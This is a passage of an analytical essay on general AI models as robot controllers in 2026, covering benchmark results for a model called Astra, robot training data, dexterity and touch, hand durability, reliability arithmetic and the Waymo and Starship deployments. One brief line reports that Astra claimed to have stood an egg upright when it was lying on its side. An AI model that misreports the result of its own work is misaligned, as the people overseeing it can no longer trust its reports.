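Dividing the work does not always give the best results, though. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra chose the gripper's positions itself on RoboMME and succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes, or 92 per cent. The best specialised model on the leaderboard reached 61 per cent. Astra needed between nine and ten calls per episode, at a total cost of 39 cents. When nothing in the scene moves by itself, choosing a few positions well may be enough to complete a task, and adding a specialised model may only introduce mistakes.

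### Astra on 120 simulated tasks

The best-known test of Astra as a robot controller is Astranomy, which Nvidia researchers published on 14 October 2026. Astranomy uses RoboLab-120, a benchmark built at Nvidia to test general-purpose robot models in realistic simulation (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026, *RoboLab*). Its 120 tasks have written instructions and test whether a model can recognise objects, understand how they relate to each other and carry out steps in order. The simulated robot is an arm with a gripper, of a type that many laboratories own.

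Nvidia's researchers gave Astra no extra training on robots. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) describes three ways they used it. In direct mode, Astra received the images and instruction and returned movements. In agent mode, it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so it could use tools and keep the whole attempt in memory. In the third mode, it supervised a specialised model.

| System on RoboLab-120 | Success rate | Cost per attempt |
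|---|---|---|
| Astra, agent mode | 74.8% | $36.40 |
| Astra, direct mode | 66.3% | $1.96 |
| Lakeside, the best specialised model at the time | 51.0% | not given |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | not given |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | not given |

Astra's lead is large, and it held up when another team ran the benchmark. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 57.1 per cent of attempts with the standard budget and 69.2 per cent with ten times that budget. Both figures are above Lakeside's, the first by only six points. Huxiu also reports that, in agent mode, vague instructions worked almost as well as standard ones, which matters in a workplace because people rarely describe a job completely.

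The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. RoboLab provides no training data for its tasks, so a model that learned from real robots must handle new tasks and simulated images at the same time. Astra had no practice on the tasks either, but it depends much less on having seen similar scenes. A company that wanted a robot for one job would first train a specialised model on that job. The specialised models are also improving quickly. FLUX 3 Action held the record on 22 September, and Lakeside's result about three weeks later was eight points higher.

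Agent mode is expensive for what it adds. Each completed task costs about $49 in agent mode and $3 in direct mode (the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate), and most of these tasks would take a person well under a minute. *RoboARCade* (2026), another simulated benchmark, had similar results. Astra succeeded in 53.5 per cent of trials, and each trial cost an average of $27.60 and took roughly 54 minutes. Showing it one successful demonstration raised the success rate to 73 per cent. Giving it written advice refined over two rounds of practice raised the rate almost as much and made a trial about $5 cheaper.

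The 39-cent episodes on RoboMME show that high costs are avoidable. The cost depends on how often the agent looks and how much it thinks before it moves, and prices for a given level of AI ability have tended to fall. Delays are harder to reduce, since a model that checks its work more carefully also takes longer. The BEHAVIOR entry took a median of 38 minutes per episode, about 17 times as long as the robot's movements alone would have taken.

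### Choosing what to do and doing it

Galbot's tests show most clearly what Astra can and can't do, because they cover grippers, fingers, legs and navigation. On ten RoboLab tasks, Astra on its own succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, compared with 18 for π0.5. Most of the tasks were jobs for one arm, such as picking up the right object and putting it in the right place.

Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts at ten RoboDojo tasks, which require two arms and more careful contact. It succeeded in 24 of 50 when combined with π0.5, which proposed each movement for Astra to accept or replace. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit.

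| RoboDojo task | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify objects | 100 | 71 | 27 |
| Classify by language | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Fold clothes | 40 | 100 | 51 |
| Put bottles in a bin | 36 | 100 | 98 |
| Build a tower | 12 | 64 | 83 |
| Form a set of mahjong tiles | 0 | 40 | 90 |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was knowing which object to move, while specialised models did best where the movement itself was hard. The combined system did well on both, even though π0.5 supplied 86 per cent of the steps. Each task was attempted only five times, so the individual scores are rough, and Galbot picked mostly tasks that were hard for π0.5, which left more room for Astra to help. But the difference between the sorting and building results is too large for either to explain.

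Tasks with simulated five-fingered hands were harder still. On ten of them, Astra alone averaged 17 points, π0.5 averaged 44 after training on 100 demonstrations of each task, and the two together averaged 62. Sometimes Astra closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. In one case it reported standing an egg upright when the egg was lying on its side. In navigation, where a robot chooses where to go and lower-level software takes it there, Astra succeeded in 92 per cent of trials that tested following a written route.

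So Moravec's old contrast between reasoning and movement still partly holds for AI models. Astra can choose a useful position for a gripper, a spatial problem that it can solve slowly and check in a picture. But coordinating several fingers while an object slips requires quick decisions, and a picture may not show what is wrong.

### OpenAI moves its robotics researchers

*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported on 13 November that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group, under chief research officer Mark Chen. The applied robotics and hardware teams moved to the division that builds products. Fortune described this as disbanding the team, while OpenAI presented it as a way to speed up its work on robots. The company still plans to show its own humanoid in 2027.

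OpenAI told Fortune that, at the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build robotics on video models such as Sora, which need some representation of how the physical world behaves. Astra and OpenAI's other general models then worked on robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took this as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

The decision is weaker evidence than the experiments, because OpenAI also had financial reasons for it. The company was losing money heavily, preparing for a possible stock market listing and cutting back on side projects, including Sora. It had also changed its mind about robots before. It closed its first robotics team in 2020 and rebuilt one in 2024, and its partnership with the humanoid robot maker Figure lasted about a year.

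Researchers disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton objected that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too big to run on board, so a robot would still need a small model in case its internet connection failed. An investor's account in Huxiu describes the same split at IROS, a large robotics conference, in late September. By that account, about a third of attendees thought language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general and specialised models to share the work, and the rest thought general models would never really manage the physical world.

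The middle view fits the evidence best for now. Combined systems did best on the tasks that needed careful contact, and they are the only ones that can wait for a slow planner without dropping something. But general models became much better at choosing movements themselves within a few months, so the best division of labour could soon change.

### The shortage of robot data

If delicate movement still requires specialised models, those models need training data. Ken Goldberg, the roboticist who pointed out the limits of learning from video, has put the data gap at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The start-up Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had trained its robot model GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real object handling, an exceptionally large amount for robot data. Played without a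 break, it would last about 31 years. The ratio of about 3,000 to 1 is only a rough guide, because an hour of handling objects is not worth the same as an hour of reading.

OpenAI gave the same reason for leaving robotics in 2020. According to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that robot data requires hardware, space and experiments. Machines also break, and recording is slow.

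On the RoboMME benchmark, the leading specialised model's success rate rose from 61 to 76 per cent when its developers used nine times more training data. This removed only about two-fifths of the failures. If each further ninefold increase cut failures by the same proportion, it would take three more to bring the failure rate below 6 per cent, or about 700 times as much data again. This is an extrapolation from two points on one benchmark, and better training methods could change the rate of improvement.

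Companies have four main ways to get the data. Teleoperation records exactly the movements a model has to learn, but every hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. OpenAI set up a laboratory in San Francisco to collect data this way. Video of people is plentiful and cheap but has the limits Goldberg pointed out.

Robots already at work can also record what they do. Physical Intelligence trained a later model, π0.7, on data from many types of robot, videos of people, and robots' own attempts, including failures. It performs delicate tasks about as well as models tuned for a single task, and it can combine skills in ways not found in its training data. This kind of flexibility made language models so useful, and earlier robot models mostly lacked it. Google DeepMind has also continued to develop specialised robot models, including Gemini Robotics 2, which is intended to control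 a robot's whole body.

Robots need data from large fleets to become useful, but customers won't buy thousands of robots until they are useful. A company that already has machines on factory floors therefore has an advantage that a company with only a better language model can't easily copy. Huxiu suggests that specialised firms should concentrate on building this advantage by collecting force and touch data and learning the methods of particular industries.

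Simulation is the fourth source. A simulated robot can practise in thousands of copies at once and never breaks. Engineers first used simulation mostly for walking, but Nvidia and others now use it for aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). General models are good at the computer work of building the simulated rooms and objects. In one experiment, Astra used camera images and movement data from a real robot to reconstruct the scene in a physics simulator and estimate the objects' physical properties. A model like Astra could therefore help train the model that steers a working robot, even if it never steers one itself. Williams expects this to speed up robotics considerably.

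### From simulation to a real robot

A robot trained in simulation has to cope with a real world that differs slightly from the simulated one. OpenAI's first robotics team addressed this with a method called domain randomisation. The team trained a robotic hand called Dactyl in simulation to turn a block, and by 2019 a Rubik's Cube, while constantly varying the friction, the weight of the object and the behaviour of the hand. Because the model had practised under thousands of different kinds of friction, it could handle real friction as another variation. The physical hand could then turn the cube even when researchers put a glove on it or tied some of its fingers together. A separate program worked out which turns would solve the puzzle.

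Dactyl shows that skills can transfer from simulation, but it needed a specialist team and extensive preparation for one object. A general model without such practice may do less well. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes an experiment in which three coding agents from before Astra learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed with a real robot. The researchers blamed friction and the unpredictable movement of the robot and the block.

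Tests of Astra outside the big simulated benchmarks have shown a similar pattern. Using a robot arm, it put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. On StationeryBench, a set of five tasks in which two robot arms handle desk objects, Astra fully completed 7 of 100 attempts, while MolmoAct2, a specialised model from the Allen Institute for AI, completed none. *VICTR* (2026) tested Astra's control of two arms from live camera images, with only five attempts per task in each condition. It describes Astra as a capable planner and identifies physical execution as the bottleneck.

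These results fill part of a gap in Binder's argument, the possibility that handling objects might be a separate skill from digital work. Astra, a general model, can now pick up, sort and place things with a gripper better than models built for the purpose. At least some of the skill carried over, and more directly than OpenAI's own researchers had expected. Much less has carried over to fitting parts together, using fingers and keeping a body balanced.

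The stricter form of the premise requires an AI system to match a person working through the same robot. The direct run on RoboMME comes close to testing this, and Astra equalled or beat the human score on 13 of the 16 tasks. But the people chose from ready-made skills instead of positioning the gripper themselves, and the tasks mostly tested memory. A person steering a real arm can also see an object slipping in time to catch it.

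The simulated scores barely measure that kind of speed, because several of these benchmarks pause the simulation while the model computes its next action. They are also a poor guide to work that depends on contact. A simulator calculates friction and bending from simplified rules, so it won't show that a real seal is sticky or a real cable is stiffer than the simulated one. Most of these tests also rely on cameras, although a fitter often judges a thread by touch. And an attempt that lasts a minute or two can't show what condition a gripper will be in after a month. A better test would have Astra and a remote human operator tighten a box of bolts using the same physical arm and cameras, and would time them both without pauses.

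## Hands, touch and durable bodies

Astra did worst at fitting parts together and coordinating fingers, where a person would rely heavily on touch. A year before Astra's release, Rodney Brooks had argued that humanoids would get stuck on this kind of work. He has built humanoid robots since 1992, but he also has a commercial interest in the question because his current company sells wheeled robots for warehouses.

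### Why Brooks thinks video is the wrong data

Companies that make humanoid robots promise a machine that can take over a worker's job without changes to the job. Brooks reasons that such a machine must handle objects about as well as the worker does. If the owner has to rearrange the workplace anyway, a simpler robot might be enough.

He then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In a second video, her fingertips are numb. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long, although she can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure,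 and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

The companies hope that a neural network can learn dexterity from enough examples, as networks learned to recognise speech, recognise images and write text. Brooks replies that engineers chose the input carefully in all three cases. For speech, they cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs to understand speech. Image networks process neighbouring pixels together and check for the same patterns across the whole picture, a design based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models receive writing, an old way of storing language, split into words and parts of words.

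People have no comparable tradition of capturing touch, and nobody can record what a fitter feels when a nut catches its thread and play it back to someone else. Tesla and Figure both announced in 2025 that they would train robots on video of people. Brooks therefore thinks they are collecting the wrong data. He also suspects that they are wrong to teach robots to turn sensor readings directly into movement, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

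Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he added that the dexterity of robots in real use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

The evidence about touch is strong, but the argument from speech, images and language to hands is an analogy, and splitting text into pieces is a fairly light way to prepare it. A reader of the 2025 essay compared its argument to the old claim that language needs grounding in the world, which language models have undermined. Enough video might similarly make up for missing touch, although the same reader doubted that anyone could afford to collect enough.

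### Tests of his argument

Later experiments support Brooks more clearly on video than on touch. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes a comparison in which 10,000 hours of glove recordings were more useful than 2 million hours of web video, with the same final training. But gloves also record finger positions much more precisely than video does, so touch may not explain the difference.

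Other results in Pei's survey concern touch more directly. When people steered a robot hand through camera tracking, with no force feedback, they never succeeded at wiping a whiteboard or typing. In another system, touch-sensitive fingertips raised success by an average of 25 per cent. But robots may need far fewer than 17,000 receptors, since one group cut the number of touch sensors on a robot hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93 per cent of its performance. Video can also help, as one project's results improved steadily when it added more hours of first-person recordings.

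Engineers have also begun to build the tools for recording touch that Brooks found missing. In 2024, Meta released Digit 360, a touch-sensing fingertip, and Sparsh, a model that represents readings from many kinds of touch sensor in a common form. Jack Clark describes Meta's more recent Tactus in *Import AI 480* as a thin knitted glove that people wear while handling objects. It measures force at the fingertips and tracks the fingers when an object hides them from the camera. Data from thousands of people wearing such gloves at work would be much closer to what Brooks wants. But Pei reports that touch sensors still differ so much that data from one hand is hard to reuse on another.

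Some companies say they have solved the problem. In May 2026 Genesis AI claimed "human-level physical manipulation capabilities" for a system that combines its own robot hand with data from people, according to The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026). The company showed it preparing food with two hands. Brooks had warned about this kind of evidence, because a hand that does one task well on video often can't do the next one. Benjie Holson's list of 15 jobs that any eight-year-old can do would be a fairer test. It includes hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

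### Hooks, substitute senses and special tools

Binder's example of amputees who work with split hooks suggests that much skilled work requires neither fingers nor skin. He gives no figures for how quickly they work or which jobs they have to avoid. A hook's user also gets some sense of the grip from the pull of the cable on the body.

A reader of Brooks's essay offered a similar example, a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He said he often finds the right object in a bag without looking, which is impossible without touch. He added that many people without arms lead great lives but can't do factory jobs unless somebody restructures the work.

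Binder expects engineers to restructure the work, so he and Brooks are partly arguing about different robots. Brooks's argument counts against a humanoid that takes over an unchanged job, but much less against a welding torch bolted to an arm. By January 2026, Brooks was himself suggesting that "the new dexterity may turn out to be special purpose", with one kind of gripper for fruit and another for small mechanical parts.

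Another reader proposed replacing touch with other senses, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks did not object, since he was criticizing the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone, but he thinks some of the sensing has to be in the skin. Pei describes hands that work without skin sensors. One estimates the moment of contact and the stiffness of an object from springs in its tendons, and another detects a grasp from the electric current its artificial muscles draw. With these methods, a robot can detect that it is holding something, but it is less likely to detect that a screw is sitting crooked between two fingertips.

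Pei cites a review of 125 papers which found that a human-like design doesn't help a hand reposition an object within its grasp. But the study that compared gloves with video found that a more human-like robot learned more from the same human recordings. The human shape may therefore be worth copying for the training data, even where a special tool or another shape would work better mechanically.

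### How a hand moves and holds on

A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a mechanism can move. A two-jaw gripper has one, because it can only open and close. The most advanced robot hands now have 20 to 22 that motors control separately. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15 to 38 per cent more stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15, with little further gain beyond 23. Xiaomi makes a 21-degree hand, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

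Moving the fingers into place is only half of a grasp. They must also press hard enough to hold the object without crushing it. A fingertip holds as long as

$$F_t \le \mu F_n$$

where $F_n$ is how hard the finger presses, $F_t$ is the sideways force on it, and $\mu$ is the friction between the two surfaces. Suppose two fingers hold a half-kilogram part, which weighs about 5 newtons, so that each carries 2.5. If $\mu$ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 5 newtons. If the part is oily and $\mu$ falls to 0.1, each has to press with 25.

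A sensor that measures only pressure can't show how close the part is to slipping, because the controller also needs the sideways force. *TacDexGrasp* (2026) therefore emphasises sensors that measure force in several directions. With such a sensor, a robot can grip with just over the minimum force needed and tighten at the first sign of movement, but it has to react quickly. *Introducing Instinct* (Lin and Sun, 2026) reports that robots from the company Dexterity read forces 500 to 2,000 times a second as they put objects down by feel. By the company's own figures, a typical placement takes 4.55 seconds, so force sensing can be fast enough for commercial work.

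### Why fingers wear out

Fingers are hard to make strong because of leverage. A force of 20 newtons at the tip of an 8-centimetre finger puts a torque of 1.6 newton-metres on the knuckle. A tendon that runs 1 centimetre from the knuckle's axis has to pull with 160 newtons, eight times the force at the tip, on every such grasp.

Designers of robot hands can put small motors inside the fingers and palm, where there is little room for strong gears or for heat to escape. They can instead put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, but tendons rub, stretch and go slack, so they need repeated adjustment. A third design uses rigid linkages, which are strong, cheap and durable but usually force several joints to move together.

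A two-jaw gripper avoids most of this because it has a single motion and room for a sturdy mechanism. A suction cup has no joints, and its soft rim adapts to the surface. Brooks says suction grippers have improved greatly since 2018 and now pick objects out of jumbled piles much better than any jointed hand. Companies have also adapted their packaging, choosing plastic bags that suction won't tear. Jointed hands have improved much more slowly, and Shaw (2026), in *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands*, says most robots still have two-finger grippers because jointed hands are expensive and difficult to deploy.

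Pei thinks durability is now a bigger obstacle than the number of joints. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, but companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object. Makers report much better results from their own tests. Honda reports more than 450,000 cycles for its new hand, including 24,000 in which it lifted 5 kilograms.

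Touch sensors have a similar problem, because a soft surface that deforms easily also tears easily. *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation* (Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson, 2026) describes tests of a fingertip whose internal camera films a soft gel as it changes shape. The researchers covered the gel with a tough polyurethane film and pressed it with 39 newtons of force 45 times a minute. All nine fingertips still worked when the tests ended after five to eight days. The surfaces of two commercial sensors began to tear after 25 to 35 minutes, although a tear does not necessarily stop a sensor from working.

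| Hand or fingertip | Test or rating | Equivalent at 10,000 grasps a day |
|---|---|---|
| Some popular hands, 5 kg object | Fail after about 50 grasps | 7 minutes |
| ORCA, an open-source hand | 10,000 cycles without failure | 1 day |
| Honda's hand, lifting 5 kg | 24,000 cycles completed | 2.4 days |
| Wuji Hand and DexHand021 Pro | More than 300,000 cycles | 30 days |
| Honda's hand, all loads | More than 450,000 cycles completed | 45 days |
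| Cottrell and colleagues' longest test | 520,000 presses, still working | 52 days |

The last column is only a rough conversion, because the loads differ from test to test. Most of these products had not failed when testing stopped, so they may last longer. Harder use can also shorten a part's life. When Cottrell and colleagues held their robotic fingertip against moving sandpaper, doubling the force cut the time before the film tore from 180 minutes to 18. Still, a hand that lasts a month or two is a consumable, and even one that survived the million cycles Pei thinks industry will require would last only 100 days at this rate.

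Strength varies as much as durability. Cheap hands can now form all 33 grips in a standard list, but one of them presses with only 2.14 newtons at the fingertip, about the weight of an apple. Their makers report about 15 newtons for the Wuji Hand and 20 for the Sharpa Wave. Tacta, another manufacturer, told The Robot Report that each finger of its hand can lift 25 newtons. Of these hands, only Tacta's could hold the oily part in the example above, and it would have no force to spare. Honda's hand reaches 50 newtons, but for no more than 150 seconds.

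None of these hands has nearly as many sensors as human skin. Honda's has 288 touch channels and Xiaomi's has 1,500 sensing points. The open-source *MIDAS Hand* (2026) has touch modules that, according to their manufacturer, detect forces as small as 0.1 newtons and locate them to within a millimetre. If the result with 21 sensors holds for other tasks, these hands may have plenty. Brooks's forecast runs to 2036, and nothing so far refutes it. But in 2026 it looks less likely to hold than it did a year earlier, mainly because factories can now buy and test strong hands with touch sensors.

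### Batteries, heat and falls

Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoids had a battery life of minutes rather than hours, though he gave no measurements. The working time lost depends on whether a robot has to stop to recharge or can swap batteries. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for one is available two-thirds of the time. If it can swap batteries in five minutes instead, it is available 96 per cent of the time. A robot bolted to the floor can run on mains power, so battery life matters more on a building site than on an assembly line.

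Heat limits how hard any electric robot can work. A motor's force rises roughly in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so pushing twice as hard produces about four times as much heat. That is probably why Honda puts a time limit on its hand's maximum force, and it helps to explain why the Unitree humanoid on the building site overheated in long sessions. Putting the motors in the forearm leaves more room for cooling but does not prevent wear. When Figure tried out its humanoids at a BMW factory, the forearm failed more often than any other part.

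Walking robots can also fall on people. Human legs are springy and recycle energy from one step to the next, while most humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to keep their balance. If a robot falls anyway, its legs may still be moving fast when they hit someone. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-sized humanoid when it walks.

Small humanoids seem harmless by comparison, but the danger rises steeply with size. The energy of a fall is

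$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is how far its centre of mass drops. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, has eight times the mass. Brooks uses this to estimate eight times the energy. But its centre of mass also drops twice as far, so the fall releases 16 times as much. Manufacturers can make the robot lighter, and many do, but a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person. In mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, could find no solid, repeatable demonstration of a robot giving an elderly person physical help, such as getting them out of bed.

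The emergency stop button is another difficulty. It cuts power to an ordinary industrial robot's motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall over. Brooks's earlier company designed a circuit that made its robot arms' motors act as brakes when the power went off, and he thinks walking robots need a similar invention. For now, companies can keep people out of the robot's work area, as factories have long done with industrial arms. Falls are therefore a serious obstacle to robots in homes and hospitals but a much smaller one in a factory without people, where a robot could also have wheels instead of legs.

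### Breakdowns and repair

A motorised robot arm can last for years. One of Brooks's Sawyer robots, a one-armed machine without legs, had logged 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous running, when a factory in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. This is a single example that Brooks chose, and it is weak evidence about the durability of robots with jointed fingers.

The share of time for which a robot is available depends on how often it fails and how long each repair takes:

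$$A = \frac{T_f}{T_f + T_r}$$

where $T_f$ is the average working time between failures and $T_r$ the average repair time, including any wait for parts. The table compares an eight-hour repair with a half-hour swap of the broken part.

| Working hours between failures | Available with 8-hour repairs | Available with half-hour swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 98% |
| 100 | 93% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 99.95% |

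A robot that fails every 20 hours is out of action more than a quarter of the time if repairs are slow. Quick part swaps would make it almost fully available, so designers increasingly build hands from replaceable parts. Three of the fingers on the *MIDAS Hand* are identical modules. Cottrell and colleagues designed a sensing surface that snaps off with a plastic prying tool, and the new one needs no wiring or recalibration.

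A fleet of robots can have high availability and still need a lot of repair work. Suppose that robots do all the repairs themselves, and that each repair takes one robot eight hours. If robots fail every 100 working hours, the fleet has to work about 9 per cent more hours than production alone requires. If they fail every 20 hours, it has to work 67 per cent more. At that failure rate, if robots took 24 hours over each repair, three times as long as people, they would need more than an hour of repair for every hour they worked. The fleet could not keep itself running unless people did some of the repairs.

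## Reliability and the tasks left over for people

A robot in perfect repair can still fail at its job, because most jobs have many steps and one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose that each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and that a mistake in one step does not make a mistake in another more likely. The chance of finishing the whole job without a mistake is then

$$P = p^n$$

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
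|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine in a machine's success rate, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, lets it take on jobs ten times as long at about the same risk of failure. A success rate that looks impressive in a demonstration can therefore be far too low for a day's work. Astra, for example, put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. At that rate, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of putting away ten blocks in a row.

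High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. After $n$ attempts without a failure, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below $3/n$. Showing that a machine gets a step right at least 99.99 per cent of the time therefore takes about 30,000 flawless attempts. Twenty flawless attempts show only that it fails less than about 15 per cent of the time.

### Noticing mistakes and trying again

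These figures assume that every mistake ruins the job, but a robot that notices a mistake can often try again. Let $q = 1 - p$ be the chance of a mistake and $d$ the chance that the robot notices it. If it gets one more try, with the same chance of success, the failure rate per step falls to

$$q' = q(1 - dp)$$

If a robot gets 99 per cent of steps right, notices nine in ten of its mistakes and retries those steps once, its failure rate drops from 1 in 100 steps to about 1 in 900. Its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, about the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes in the first place. If it notices only half of its mistakes, the chance is 60 per cent.

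Some mistakes are hard to notice, as when Astra reported that an egg lying on its side was standing upright. Others, such as stripping a thread, are impossible to undo. A second try may also fail for the same reason as the first. For example, a bolt that jammed on a misaligned plate will probably jam again.

A robot that can't fix a mistake can stop and ask a person for help. If it makes one such mistake per 100 steps, it would ask about once per 100-step job. Helping might take a person a few seconds or most of a shift, depending on whether they can do it remotely and how many robots they help.

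### Waymo's cars and the people who help them

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began in 2009, according to the investment research site Sacra. Lee recalls in his discussion with Cotra that Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles with no one at the wheel, 14 years after the project began. By June 2026 the total had reached 271 million miles.

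Waymo's paid rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News reported 500,000 in March 2026, so rides had doubled about every six months for almost three years. Growth then seems to have slowed. In early November Sacra still reported more than 500,000, although Waymo (2025) had aimed for a million by the end of 2026.

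Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on city streets. The company's safety data show 0.01 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for people driving in the same areas, excluding freeways. Such crashes are so rare that the cars would have needed about 14 million miles without one to show that they were safer than people. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage when it counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, though they did worse than people in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

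A car can drive safely and still need human help to finish some trips. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September 2026, which was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once in 25 rides. A car that completes 99.5 per cent of miles without such a stop is therefore still a long way from working alone. Waymo has said that requests per mile are falling, but the rate of these stops was the same as in the previous quarter.

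When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, it sends a request to a pool of human agents, who might check whether a passenger has left or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car and can reject the advice. It also resolves most requests before anyone answers, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice. Markey's office doubts that the cars always reject dangerous advice, citing a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car.

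Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week. The average ride in 2025 lasted about 16 minutes, so roughly 650 cars would have been carrying passengers at any moment, or about nine per agent. The agents may also have had plenty of spare time, since at the rate later recorded in California each would have handled fewer than two stops an hour, although they have other duties.

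Far more of the people supporting Waymo's fleet work on site than as remote agents, so most of the remaining human work requires someone to be there. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians, builders, security guards and staff who get the cars ready for passengers, and says the company brings hundreds of jobs to the cities it serves. Somebody also has to tow a car that can't move.

### What slowed Waymo down

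Until about 2023, software was the main cause of delay. Waymo could modify ordinary cars, and it had little reason to build a large fleet before the cars could drive themselves. Software problems returned in 2026. In May, Waymo stopped its freeway rides because cars were driving into construction zones, and it began resuming them in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same closed section of a freeway near San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Six days later, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways. The underlying problem was the software, and Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply.

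Waymo says its cars pass safely through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). At that volume, a fleet with 99.99 per cent reliability would make about one mistake a day. The cars all run much the same software, so their mistakes are correlated. About 3,800 of them were recalled in May after some drove onto flooded roads, the Miami Herald reported. Shared software also allows one correction to fix every car.

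Regulation also caused a shorter delay. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) took from 28 January to 14 August to approve a large expansion of Waymo's service area. Part of that time passed before Waymo supplemented its request in May.

The supply of vehicles could matter more from now on. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It will need new models to reach that number, and in August only about 300 of its new Ojai vans were in service (ChinaTechNews, *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*, 2026). However, a shortage of cars probably did not limit rides in California that summer. Cars there drove 48 per cent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41 per cent in the previous quarter, and Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster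 than demand.

A shortage of money has not obviously held Waymo back. The company announced a $16 billion investment round (Waymo, 2026) and borrowed another $5 billion in September. Sacra estimates that its revenue was running at only $355 million a year in February. Few companies could raise 45 times their annual revenue, so a competitor with the same software but no wealthy parent might have expanded much more slowly.

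Lee cites Waymo as a technology that basically works but will need years to spread, because building factories and getting permits takes time. That describes Waymo's city service well, but in November 2026 software still limited its freeway service.

### Why Starship's robots spread slowly

Starship's delivery robots could work with much less capable software, because a robot moving at four miles an hour can usually stop safely. Lee suspects that poor reliability, maintenance and thin profits have slowed the robots' spread, and simple arithmetic shows how these causes could combine.

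A robot delivering lunch to a customer a mile away needs half an hour for the round trip, so it can make at most two such deliveries an hour, and only while people are ordering. Suppose each delivery earns $2 after routine costs, and a worker paid $24 an hour needs half an hour to reach and free a stuck robot. Each rescue then costs $12, as much as six deliveries earn. Rescues cost an average of 12 cents per delivery if the robot gets stuck once in 100 deliveries, but $1.20, more than half the earnings, if it gets stuck once in ten.

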